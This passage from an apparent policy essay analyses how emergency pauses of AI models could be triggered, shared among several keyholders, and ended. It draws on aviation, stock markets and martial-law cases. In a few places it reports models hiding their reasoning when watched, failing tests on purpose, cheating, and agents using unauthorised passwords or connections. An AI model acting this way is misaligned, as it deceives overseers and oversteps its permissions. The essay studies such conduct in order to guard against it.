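| Agency head | Hours | Classified intelligence, but mostly secondhand knowledge of the model | The government's priorities | The president or the industry |
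| Court | Days to weeks | What the parties bring | Reluctance to act without proof | Hard to capture, easy to keep uninformed |
| Several bodies jointly | As slow as the last approval needed | Combined | Partly cancels out | Anyone who controls enough of them |

Technical employees are the obvious people to trigger a pause because they may be the first to see a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to Toyota, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it. But many people who have the authority to stop don't use it. Perez cites a finding that pilots abort only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abort every one. A junior engineer who thinks she may have misread a log has more reason to hold back than a pilot, who is trained, has a clear rule to follow and is personally in danger.

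Some employees will also be wrong because they lack information that others have. For example, another team may already have explained the strange result that worried them. After a refinery fire in 2012, California adopted a compromise under which any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

Company leaders know the most and can stop without proving anything, but their motives are the problem, since every week of delay gives rivals a chance to take customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) credits OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It adds that outside testers then told the company they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A law should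 leave companies free to stop themselves, but it would be unwise to rely on them to do so.

An agency head may order a pause too late or too soon. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The American regulator had certified the aircraft, so grounding it meant admitting that its approval might have been wrong. This may not explain the delay, but an agency that has approved an AI model would have the same reason to hesitate before pausing it. A feud with the developer would give an agency a reason to hurry.

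American law sometimes requires a court order to stop a dangerous activity. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a judge to act. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is not practicable. The Clean Air Act's approach seems better suited to a fast-moving AI danger. A judge who cannot test a model would have to rely on the agency's account or the company's, and hearing both properly takes time.

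An independent technical body seems the best choice in theory to hold the power to pause AI, since its staff could repeat a test and would gain little from the result. But it needs the companies' cooperation or a legal right of access, and most of the people able to test the newest models come from the companies that build them. No single holder of the power is satisfactory, which is the main argument for requiring several to agree.

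### Two keys out of three

Suppose that an agency director, an independent laboratory and a panel of engineers each vote on whether to stop a model. Each votes to stop 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that the three make their mistakes independently.

When the danger is real, all three vote to stop with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. A rule requiring at least two keys therefore stops 89.6 percent of dangerous models and misses 10.4 percent. It also stops 2.8 percent of harmless models.

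| Rule | Real dangers missed | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree leads to fewer false alarms and fewer missed dangers than relying on a single keyholder. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly half of the real dangers, because any one doubter can prevent a stop.

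The improvement disappears if the holders are not independent. If all three trust the same test report, they will be right or wrong together, so the error rates return to 20 and 10 percent and the two extra signatures only add delay. In June, for instance, approval from a second department would have added little if that department had relied on the same account of Amazon's test.

The two-key rule also fails if the holders usually miss the danger, because a vote among them is then slightly more likely to miss it than one holder alone. If each notices only 40 percent of real dangers, one holder misses 60 percent and the two-key rule misses 64.8 percent. This matters for AI because the worst danger may be one that nobody has seen before.

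Joint triggers are most useful against pretexts. A director with a grudge who can order a pause alone can stop a harmless model whenever she likes. If she needs one of two honest colleagues to agree, she succeeds 19 percent of the time. But if she can fire one of them, she effectively controls two votes and succeeds every time. Industry can also weaken the rule by controlling one of the three voters. If that person never votes to stop, the other two must both agree, and the rule misses 36 percent of real dangers.

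If several parties must approve a pause, a legislature has to ask who appoints them, who pays them and whether each can run its own test. Three agency heads who answer to the same president are closer to one independent check than to three.

Getting a second key-holder's approval need not take long. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US government system, set up in 1959, for sending urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver such a message in under ten minutes. If key-holders have a secure line, deputies and regular practice, judging the evidence should be the slow part. Bureau of AI rightly asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure in the current proposals.

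### Separating the person who declares from the one who gains

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes between who declares an emergency and who then exercises the powers it creates. Its typology supports the principle that these should be different bodies, as when a Roman consul named someone else dictator. This separation matters because, as Bjørnskov and colleagues put it, extra powers give an executive a political incentive to declare emergencies.

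Article 16 of the French constitution departs from the principle. The president must consult other officials, but he alone decides whether to take emergency powers, and he is the one who holds them. Charles de Gaulle used it in April 1961 against a revolt by generals in Algeria. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. The revolt was real, but he did not have to persuade anyone else that the emergency was continuing.

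The agency is the most likely to gain power from an AI pause, since a company whose product is offline has a strong reason to give officials what they want. Rivals also gain, because they may pick up the company's customers. The principle therefore suggests that an independent technical body should decide whether the evidence meets the legal standard, and that the agency should order a stop only if it does. The technical body should get no new powers or money from finding that the standard is met. A competitor's report, like Amazon's, could start an inquiry but not decide its outcome.

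The hard case arises when only the executive knows about the danger. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a foreign military service has broken into Lark 3 and will use it against hospitals on Friday. An independent laboratory can't discover this by testing the model, and the agency may fear that telling anyone will expose the informant.

Defenders of executive power often claim that only the executive has the information and speed to handle any crisis. *The Bound Executive* (2021) examined this claim against countries' responses to the pandemic and found that executives were still constrained. But a pandemic is a fairly easy crisis to oversee, because hospitals and statisticians outside the government can count the sick.

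Secret surveillance is a closer comparison. US law lets the Attorney General authorize emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but the government must apply to a special court within seven days. The judges read classified evidence, so secrecy does not by itself rule out a second decision-maker. However, they normally hear only the government's side and depend on it for the facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The court had approved all four applications.

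A small technical panel with security clearances could do better. It might be unable to check the informant, but it could question the analysts and test whether Lark 3 can do what they fear. If the attack is hours away, the executive should probably be able to start the pause alone and justify it to the panel the next day.

This exception should stay narrow, because the executive is rarely the only one who knows about an AI danger. Amazon found the flaw in June, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion in July. An official who claims to have unique information should at least have to explain why nobody else could have it.

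### Easy to start, harder to extend

Any one of the three key-holders could stop a model for a day, but extending the stop would take two of them. If each key-holder votes the same way on both days, the results follow from two rows of the earlier table. The model is stopped on the first day in 99.2 percent of real dangers. Of harmless models, 27.1 percent are stopped on the first day, but only 2.8 percent stay offline longer. In 9.6 percent of real dangers, the model is stopped on the first day but the stop is not extended. That share should fall if the key-holders repeat the test during the first day, since they will know more when they vote again.

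Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar arrangement for a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run immediately. That person might have to send a justification to the risk and compliance monitoring teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, they would report it to the project's board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, and the board would make the final decision on whether to extend the pause or resume training.

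She recognizes that a saboteur could use this power to slow the project. One alternative is to let employees only request a halt and have another team quickly review the request. But she does not rule out a system becoming uncontrollable within hours or minutes, and then even a quick review might be too slow. She would therefore let the halt begin and require senior approval after about an hour.

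Railways offer some evidence that misuse is tolerable when each stoppage is short. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. An operator can tolerate delays of that length, but it could not tolerate a month-long stoppage every time a passenger pulled an alarm.

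A short halt is also much less disruptive for a training run than for a deployed model. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually continue from the last copy and lose only some computing time. Hospitals using Lark 3 may not be able to go an hour without it. It therefore makes sense to let every engineer halt training, but to let fewer people withdraw a model from the public.

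A weak point of the proposal is that every emergency halt would go through a single intermediary, a designated member of staff. The post would rotate, and the holder would avoid interacting with the model so that it could not persuade him to leave it running. The president could also order a halt, but the order would go through the same person because the data center would have no connection to outside networks. If the intermediary is asleep, has been bribed or disagrees with the order, neither the newest engineer nor the president can stop the run. Adding a second intermediary who could act alone would be an easy improvement.

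It is also unclear what happens if no senior person replies within the hour. Longer pauses need approval, which suggests that the halt should lapse. But Hastings-Woodhouse also wants technical teams to make a safety case to the board before training resumes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. She concedes that nobody may be able to produce a full safety case for very advanced models. If so, an engineer's one-hour halt could last indefinitely.

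Some blockchain protocols use a "pause guardian" to separate the power to start a pause more sharply from the power to end it. At Compound, a lending protocol, the guardian can quickly suspend functions such as new borrowing, but only the wider governance process can switch them back on. The guardian also can't stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money, so it can't withhold their money and demand something for its release.

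The limits can prevent a quick response. In September 2021, a faulty update made Compound pay out tens of millions of dollars in excess rewards. The guardian had no power over reward payments, and any correction had to go through a governance process that took about seven days. A narrow emergency power is safer only in emergencies it covers, and nobody can foresee every kind of emergency.

### Automatic triggers and stock markets

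Each of these designs relies on someone deciding to act. A trigger can also be automatic, so that a measurement starts the pause and it doesn't depend on anyone's courage or honesty at the time. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that refineries and chemical plants already have systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

The best-known automatic pauses are stock-market circuit breakers. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13 percent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the day.

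As the pandemic spread in March 2020, stocks fell to the first threshold on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. After trading resumed, stocks never fell to the second threshold. Some investors surely used the halts to find out what was happening. It is harder to say whether the halts prevented a worse crash.

China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under its new rule, a 5 percent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed for the day. The same thing happened on 7 January within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night.

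The usual explanation is that the two thresholds were too close together. Once the market had fallen 5 percent, investors feared it would soon close and hurried to sell, which pushed the loss toward 7 percent. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so the rule didn't cause the whole decline, but it probably made the closures more likely. The 5 percent threshold was also low for a market as volatile as China's.

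An AI company could react to a threshold in a similar way. If a test score above some level would stop training, a company close to that level might rush to finish before the next test, or train the model to score just below it. The rule would then speed up training or make the test results less reliable.

Automatic triggers can also fail because people misread the alarms or tamper with the system. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded, but operators mistook them for a familiar minor problem, and the chemical release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators found malicious software designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Anyone who could tamper with an AI trigger could disable it before an attack or set it off to harm a company.

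### Which AI measurements could start a pause

A stock index suits an automatic rule because it is public, updates constantly and measures the price fall the rule responds to. Few AI measurements have these qualities.

Scores on capability tests are probably the worst evidence for triggering a pause, though they are the obvious choice. They can jump between one model and the next. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, when a model from a few months earlier had scored 2 percent. A threshold of 10 percent would have seemed distant until that one release crossed it. Once models solve nearly every problem on a test, the score also no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a merely good one, so the regulator needs a new test and has to argue over the threshold again.

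The model can also distort its own score. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that Astra recognized around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Perez cites research in which models deliberately failed tests when passing would have kept them from release, and a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat. Deliberate failure can hide a danger, and cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so an automatic rule based on scores would make both kinds of error.

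The amount of computing power used in training is harder for a model to fake. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, at the time she wrote, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's policy called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Compute is a fairly weak indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous, so it is a poor reason for an emergency stop. Reaching a set amount of compute could reasonably trigger a short scheduled pause to test the model before training continues.

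Events are more promising triggers than scores. A rule could halt a test whenever an agent connects to the open internet without permission, uses a password nobody gave it or switches off its own logging. These are things the agent has done, so there is less to argue about. Such a rule might have stopped OpenAI's agents in July before they reached Hugging Face, but only if monitoring could detect the connection.

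Monitors can sometimes catch a violation before it happens. Perez describes a study of agents that drift gradually beyond their task, in which a simple monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance. That figure doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt an agent doing nothing wrong. Such false alarms may not matter much for one agent, which a person can check and restart within minutes, but they matter a great deal for a model used by thousands of businesses. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive at the security company Illumio said that a switch triggered too aggressively or without clear standards could itself cause economic harm.

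Hastings-Woodhouse would add a trigger that stops the project from making its models more capable if there is clear evidence that researchers cannot develop reliable tests in time. This would keep a model from becoming easier to release as it becomes harder to test. It would also have applied to Astra, whose testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. But the trigger might apply to every frontier model for years, which would make it a general pause on AI development rather than an emergency measure. Voters and legislators should decide openly on a pause that broad, and it should not be hidden in a technical rule about test reliability.

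## Who may lift a pause, and when it must end

A pause can end when whoever imposed it lifts it, when a legislature or court ends it, or when it reaches a date fixed in advance. Most emergency laws give opponents some way to object, but whether the order expires or continues when nobody acts usually matters more.

### When nobody acts

Suppose that 100 pauses have been in force for a month. In 60 of them the danger is still there, and in the other 40 it has passed or never existed. The legislature is supposed to review all of them but reviews only half of each group, and its decisions are always correct. If a pause lasts until someone ends it, 20 unjustified pauses stay in force and no justified pause ends. If a pause lapses unless the legislature renews it, 30 justified pauses end and no unjustified pause stays in force.

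A lapse rule looks worse on these invented numbers, but the share of pauses that come to a vote would not stay at half. Under a lapse rule, the agency needs the vote, and it has the evidence, staff and public attention to get one. If it gets a vote in 95 percent of the cases where the danger is real, only three justified pauses lapse. Under the other rule, the company needs the vote, but it may never have seen the evidence, and few legislators want to reopen a question that could get them blamed for a disaster.

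A lapse rule therefore puts the work on the party best able to do it. The rule doesn't help much if one of the three lapsed pauses was preventing a catastrophe.

### Fixed dates, ratification and rising majorities

The simplest design is a fixed sunset. In Poland, the president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, by 60 days. In *The Emergency Constitution*, a proposal for governing democracies after terrorist attacks, Ackerman (2004) objects that the Polish emergency must end regardless of conditions. He thinks this gap between law and reality invites officials to break the law. Under the same limits, if Lark 3 were still stealing passwords on day 150, the agency would have to let it back or stretch another statute to keep it paused.

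Under a ratification rule, an order lapses within days unless a second body approves it. Romania's parliament, for example, must approve an emergency within five days. The rule provides a check on the initial decision, but it doesn't require another review if the order is still in force six months later. Germany's gravest kind of emergency, the "state of defense", needs a two-thirds vote to begin but then continues until both houses vote to end it.

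Requiring repeated renewal helps only if the vote is hard to win. Israel's parliament can declare an emergency for no more than a year at a time, but a simple majority can renew it any number of times. When Ackerman wrote, Israel had been under a state of emergency since its founding.

His own design makes each renewal harder than the last. The executive may act alone for one week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting. The emergency then needs a simple majority, which keeps it going for two or three months, and after that the required majority rises every two months. In a chamber of 100 members who all vote, it works like this:

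| Stage | Length | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | 1 week (2 if the legislature is not sitting) | None | None |
| First approval | 2 to 3 months | 51 | 50 |
| Second approval | 2 months | 60 | 41 |
| Third approval | 2 months | 70 | 31 |
| Each later approval | 2 months | 80 | 21 |

A government with 62 seats can extend the emergency without opposition votes for a little over four months, if the first approval lasts two. At the next vote it needs eight opposition votes, and two months later it needs eighteen. A party with 21 seats can't block approval at the start, but after about six months it can end the emergency by voting no.

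In South Africa's shorter version, a simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60 percent. Ackerman noticed that the ruling party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, so it might renew an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes. Orbán's two-thirds majority in Hungary would also have met a 60 percent threshold, but not one of 70 percent.

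Ackerman expects the later votes to improve officials' behavior from the first day, since they know they will need their opponents' support. Legislators who have backed the emergency twice can also vote against it the third time without seeming soft on terrorism. But he recognizes that a government that needs opposition votes has more reason to hide its mistakes, so he would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. An AI pause would need the same safeguards, because legislators cannot properly judge whether to renew it if only the agency has the logs.

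The scheme suits terrorism better than AI. The danger often fades after a single attack, so requiring more agreement as time passes is reasonable. But a model that nobody knows how to make safe is as dangerous in month seven as in month one, and by then its developer has to win over only 21 legislators instead of 50. Rising majorities therefore seem to suit a general state of emergency better than an order against one model with a known flaw.

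### South Korea, December 2024

Under South Korea's constitution, martial law continues until the president lifts it, which he must do if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralyzing the government with impeachments and budget cuts. *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) describes the next six hours. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the Assembly, and some members climbed over the walls. The first martial law decree banned the Assembly's activities, but the constitution did not allow this ban. Around midnight, more than 200 soldiers arrived by helicopter. Some broke windows and entered the building at about 12:45 a.m., and staff held them off with fire extinguishers.

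At 1:01 a.m., the 190 of 300 members who had managed to get in voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it at 4:30 a.m.

The demand needed 151 votes, so if the police had kept out forty more members, no valid vote could have taken place that night. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had tried to prevent the vote. According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of the verdict, he told a commander that the members did not seem to have a quorum yet and ordered him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. The judges attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did not try very hard.

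The Assembly's right to end martial law worked, but only because enough people took risks to use it. Under a lapse rule, which ends martial law unless the Assembly approves it, the same blockade would have hurt Yoon by preventing the Assembly from meeting to give its approval. Six parties proposed an amendment that would end martial law if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours (The Dong-Ilbo, *Parties push reform as PPP resists amendment*, 2026). The current constitution sets neither a deadline for the president to obey the Assembly nor a penalty if he refuses.

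The amendment needed 191 votes, and Yoon's former party had enough seats to stop it. The party boycotted one vote in May 2026 and then filibustered, and the speaker gave up, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. The next speaker promised in November to keep pushing for constitutional revision (The Korea Herald's *Natl. Assembly speaker vows push for constitutional revision* (2026)).

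A 48-hour limit could not replace the right to demand an end to martial law. If the members had waited for the deadline, martial law could have lasted eight times as long as it did. The proposed amendment sensibly includes both the limit and the right.

The Constitutional Court took much longer, removing Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, 122 days after the declaration. It held that judges can review even a highly political decision like this one, and it found no crisis that could have justified martial law. *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon* reports that the vote was 8–0. Removal was less certain in December, when the court had only six judges because three of its nine seats had been vacant since October. Removal takes six votes, so one dissenting judge could have kept Yoon in office.

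In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judge said twice that the essence of the case was sending troops to the Assembly (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Ex-President Yoon found guilty of leading insurrection, sentenced to life*, 2026). Yoon has appealed, and the appeals court plans to rule on 26 January 2027. A separate seven-year sentence is already final. It covers denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using security forces to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In November the Supreme Court called the declaration unconstitutional and illegal, but it sent the former prime minister's 15-year sentence back to a lower court (Anews, *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence*, 2026).

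None of these rulings shortened martial law, but they may well deter the next president. An agency director who ignores a vote to lift an AI pause, however, is unlikely to face prison. A statute could therefore void the pause order as soon as the vote passes, so that the company can switch its model back on without waiting for the director to obey.

A court may need months to decide whether a model is dangerous, but only an afternoon to decide whether fourteen days have passed without a vote. Ackerman doesn't trust judges to manage a panic on their own, but he gives them roughly this supporting role of enforcing the timetable.

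### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, when emergencies declared as early as 1933 were still technically in force. The Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not require the president's signature.

That power lasted seven years, until the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president who wants to keep an emergency in place needs the support of only 34 senators.

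In 2019 the House of Representatives voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed, and the emergency continued. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

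The Act also ends each emergency on its anniversary unless the president renews it, but the president is the one who holds the emergency powers, and he needs only a signature to extend them. In recent years, between forty and fifty of these emergencies have been in force at a time. The oldest concerns Iran and dates from November 1979, and every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed it. The next oldest, over weapons of mass destruction, dates from 1994. Most of these emergencies support sanctions that Congress would probably approve if asked, so each is fairly harmless on its own. An AI agency that could renew its own orders every year would face just as little resistance.

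Legislators can also give up their own power to force a vote on ending an emergency. The Act sets deadlines that force a vote on any resolution to end one. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that no remaining day of the session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, so the deadline for a vote could not arrive that session.

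*Chadha* does not bar a lapse rule, because Congress would extend an emergency by passing an ordinary law for the president to sign. To keep an emergency in force, the president would then need a majority in both houses, instead of the third of one house needed to sustain a veto. Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to create such a rule in 2019, with a limit of thirty days, but it did not pass.

### Pennsylvania's cap and Frazier's fourteen days

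Pennsylvania had a similar, smaller dispute. In June 2020 its legislature voted to end the governor's Covid-19 emergency, but the state's highest court ruled that the governor could veto the resolution. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that the legislature can end an emergency without the governor's signature, and a declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

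Kevin Frazier wants states to settle such rules for AI before they need them. In an October 2026 Cato Institute article, he complains that the pandemic reforms in Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere were reactive and needlessly partisan because they came after governors had already used the powers. He would require objective, verifiable findings before a governor declares an AI emergency, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. A laboratory's internal warning would not be enough by itself. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would last for a fixed time and need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list the powers that a governor may use in an AI emergency.

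The requirement of new evidence is the most useful part. Without it, the legislature could vote every few weeks on the same test report. To keep Lark 3 offline, the agency would have to show that the model still misbehaves after Larkfield's repairs, rather than rely on the two failed runs from the first Monday. It can do this while the model is offline.

It is less clear that a legislature is the right body to renew an order. The Texas legislature meets in regular session for 140 days every two years, so the governor would usually have to call a special session within the two weeks. Few legislators can judge test logs. An independent technical panel would probably be better at deciding whether to renew an order against a single model, but a legislature should decide whether a governor may keep general emergency powers.

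Schwab (2026) argues that the recent state limits on governors were a shortsighted overcorrection. He distinguishes "structural disablements", which paralyze the response to a crisis, from "principled constraints", which add accountability without reducing the capacity to respond. A lapse rule adds accountability if legislators have to meet and vote, but it can disable the response if opponents can block renewal by not attending.

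Something close to this happened in Pennsylvania in August 2021. The governor had kept an emergency over opioid overdoses in force since January 2018. Under the new rule he needed the legislature's approval to extend it. Legislative leaders declined, and the emergency expired while overdose deaths in the state were near their peak. The legislators could argue that a declaration more than three years old was no longer an emergency measure, and that the state could treat addiction under ordinary law. Much of the state's work on overdoses did continue under ordinary law.

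### When the danger outlasts the deadline

An AI danger may still be there when the order expires, but the company will want it to expire because it loses revenue every day, and it can afford lobbyists. If an order lapses unless a vote extends it, the company only has to prevent the vote, as Yoon's party did with the amendment in Seoul. Some of the company's rivals will lobby for the pause to continue, but most of the people who would be harmed by an early return don't know that they would be.

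This is a good objection to a rule that ends the pause itself. It is much weaker against one that ends only the emergency order, because the agency can meanwhile complete the ordinary procedure and obtain an ordinary pause with proper findings. But the emergency order has to last long enough for the agency to do this. In the Larkfield example, the ordinary procedure took 38 days. With the model already offline, the agency could skip the two-week trial of a milder measure, so it would have its findings on day 9, Larkfield's reply by day 19 and the panel's decision on day 24. A 14-day limit would put Lark 3 back online for ten days before the decision, and a 21-day limit for three. The legislature should either allow slightly more time than a prompt ordinary procedure takes or let the panel grant one short extension.

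When an order expires without a decision, the law could also let the model return only to a limited group of monitored customers until someone decides. The company would regain part of its business, and if the model turned out to be dangerous, far fewer people would be exposed to it.

If mistakenly letting one pause lapse could kill millions, even these protections may not be enough. It is then reasonable to set no end date and let the pause last until the company meets stated conditions, as aviation regulators already do.

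### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned

Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX in the United States on 13 March 2019. Its order had no expiry date and was to last until the FAA changed or rescinded it, which it did 20 months later.

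The FAA lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020 and published the conditions for its return. Boeing had to change the flight-control software so that MCAS compared two sensors instead of relying on one, acted only once per event and could never overpower the pilot. Airlines had to install the new software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly each stored aircraft without passengers before using it again. Pilots had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had earlier worked hard to avoid.

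The FAA, rather than Boeing, certified the repair to the 737 MAX. FAA pilots flew the tests, regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union helped evaluate the training, and the FAA took public comments on the proposed changes. It also decided to inspect every newly built 737 MAX itself, a job it had previously delegated to Boeing.

The aircraft returned to service gradually. A Brazilian airline carried the first passengers in December 2020, and American Airlines followed later that month. Canada and Europe approved the aircraft in January 2021 after their own reviews. Chinese airlines did not resume regular passenger flights until January 2023.

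A hard 90-day limit would have ended the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 June 2019. Later that month, FAA pilots in a simulator found another flaw, in how the flight computer handled a certain kind of failure. A wiring problem emerged months later. Boeing meanwhile kept predicting an early return, and in December 2019 the head of the FAA told Boeing's chief executive that the schedule was unrealistic. A rule that allowed only one renewal could have been deadly, but requiring renewal every 90 days would probably have done no harm, since the FAA had new evidence each time.

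The grounding is a strong argument for pauses that end on conditions instead of dates, but it had advantages that an AI pause may lack. The crashes were visible to everyone, and investigators knew fairly soon which system to suspect. The FAA had approved the aircraft itself and had little to gain by keeping it on the ground. Foreign regulators would have noticed if the FAA's conditions had made no sense. In the case of AI, an agency director with a grudge could use an order without an end date to keep a rival's model offline for years. A law that allows such orders should at least require an outside body to confirm regularly that the conditions are still necessary.

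Meeting the 2020 conditions also did not prove that the aircraft was sound, because they addressed only the flaws that investigators had found by then. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to reinstall its bolts, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection.

### What a model should have to show

Perez points out that current AI laws barely cover this stage, although Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned step by step. The 737 MAX case suggests what an order against Lark 3 could contain.

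| | 737 MAX | Lark 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The repair | New software, separated wiring | The model no longer uses passwords nobody gave it, by any path |
| Who checks it | FAA pilots, with foreign regulators | A laboratory that neither Larkfield nor the agency controls |
| What users need | Simulator training | A warning, and a way to switch off risky tools |
| How it returns | Aircraft by aircraft, country by country | First to a small group of monitored customers |

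The agency should write the conditions for lifting the pause into the order. Larkfield should be able to meet them by its own efforts, which Anthropic could not be sure of doing in June. The agency will sometimes have to add a condition later, as the FAA did with the wiring, but it should then have to cite something it has learned since issuing the order.

The conditions should also specify how many clean test runs are required. Lark 3 misbehaved in two of forty test runs, or 5 percent. If Larkfield repaired nothing, another forty runs would all be clean with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. With ninety runs, that probability falls to about 1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves less than once in a thousand runs, the laboratory needs about 3,000 clean runs. These estimates hold only if the model behaves in tests as it does at work, which is doubtful for models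 that can recognize a test. Larkfield also shouldn't know the tests in advance, or it may train the model to pass them without removing the fault.

No number of tests can settle that doubt, so some of the evidence has to come from the model's return to service. Suppose the repaired model still misuses a password once in 10,000 tasks. If 200 monitored customers together give it 10,000 tasks a day, the fault should appear about seven times in the first week, and the chance that it never appears is less than one in a thousand. If all 5,000 customers returned at once and used the model at the same rate, there would be about 175 incidents that week. The smaller group is large enough to reveal a fault this frequent, but not one that appears once in ten million tasks or one that the model hides while it is being monitored.

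The laboratory should decide whether Lark 3 has met the conditions, and the director should need its agreement to lift the pause. Otherwise, Larkfield might offer her something in return for lifting it instead of making the model safer. Each stage also needs its own test for moving to the next and a date by which the agency must object. Without these, she could approve the first 200 customers, announce that the pause is over and leave the other 4,800 waiting indefinitely.

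## Restarting a pause after it has been lifted

Suppose the law limits an agency director's emergency orders to 14 days. If she can reissue her order against Lark 3 as soon as it expires, 26 orders in a row will keep the model offline for 364 days, and she never has to ask anyone for an extension. Banning back-to-back orders would barely help, because she could wait one day after each order and still keep Lark 3 offline for 14 days out of every 15.

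Yet a legislature can't simply forbid restarts. A repaired model may fail again, and the agency then needs to stop it the same day.

### What has changed since the last pause

The director restarts a pause honestly when she is responding to something that nobody knew when the first pause ended. If a customer's logs show that Lark 3 used a stolen password a week after its return, the repair has failed, and she has a stronger case than she had the first time. But if she cites the same two test runs and calls the danger "unauthorized access" instead of "loss of control", she is renewing the old order under another name only because it ended. Comparing the evidence behind the two orders will usually reveal such a renewal.

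The director may want to restart a pause because of an old log that her staff never read. The log may show a real danger, but an agency could also hold such evidence back until it needed a reason to restart. Courts face a similar problem when the loser of a lawsuit asks for a new trial because of new evidence, and they generally ask whether the loser could have found it earlier with reasonable effort. A strict version of that test for AI would leave a dangerous model running because the agency had been careless. It seems better to let the director use the old log but require someone else to approve the restart.

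The danger may also be unchanged if the first pause ended for a legal reason and not because anyone had fixed the problem. This happened in Michigan in 2020 and in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

### Michigan, 2020

Michigan had two emergency laws. A 1976 law required the governor to end an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extended it, while a 1945 law let an emergency last until the governor declared it over.

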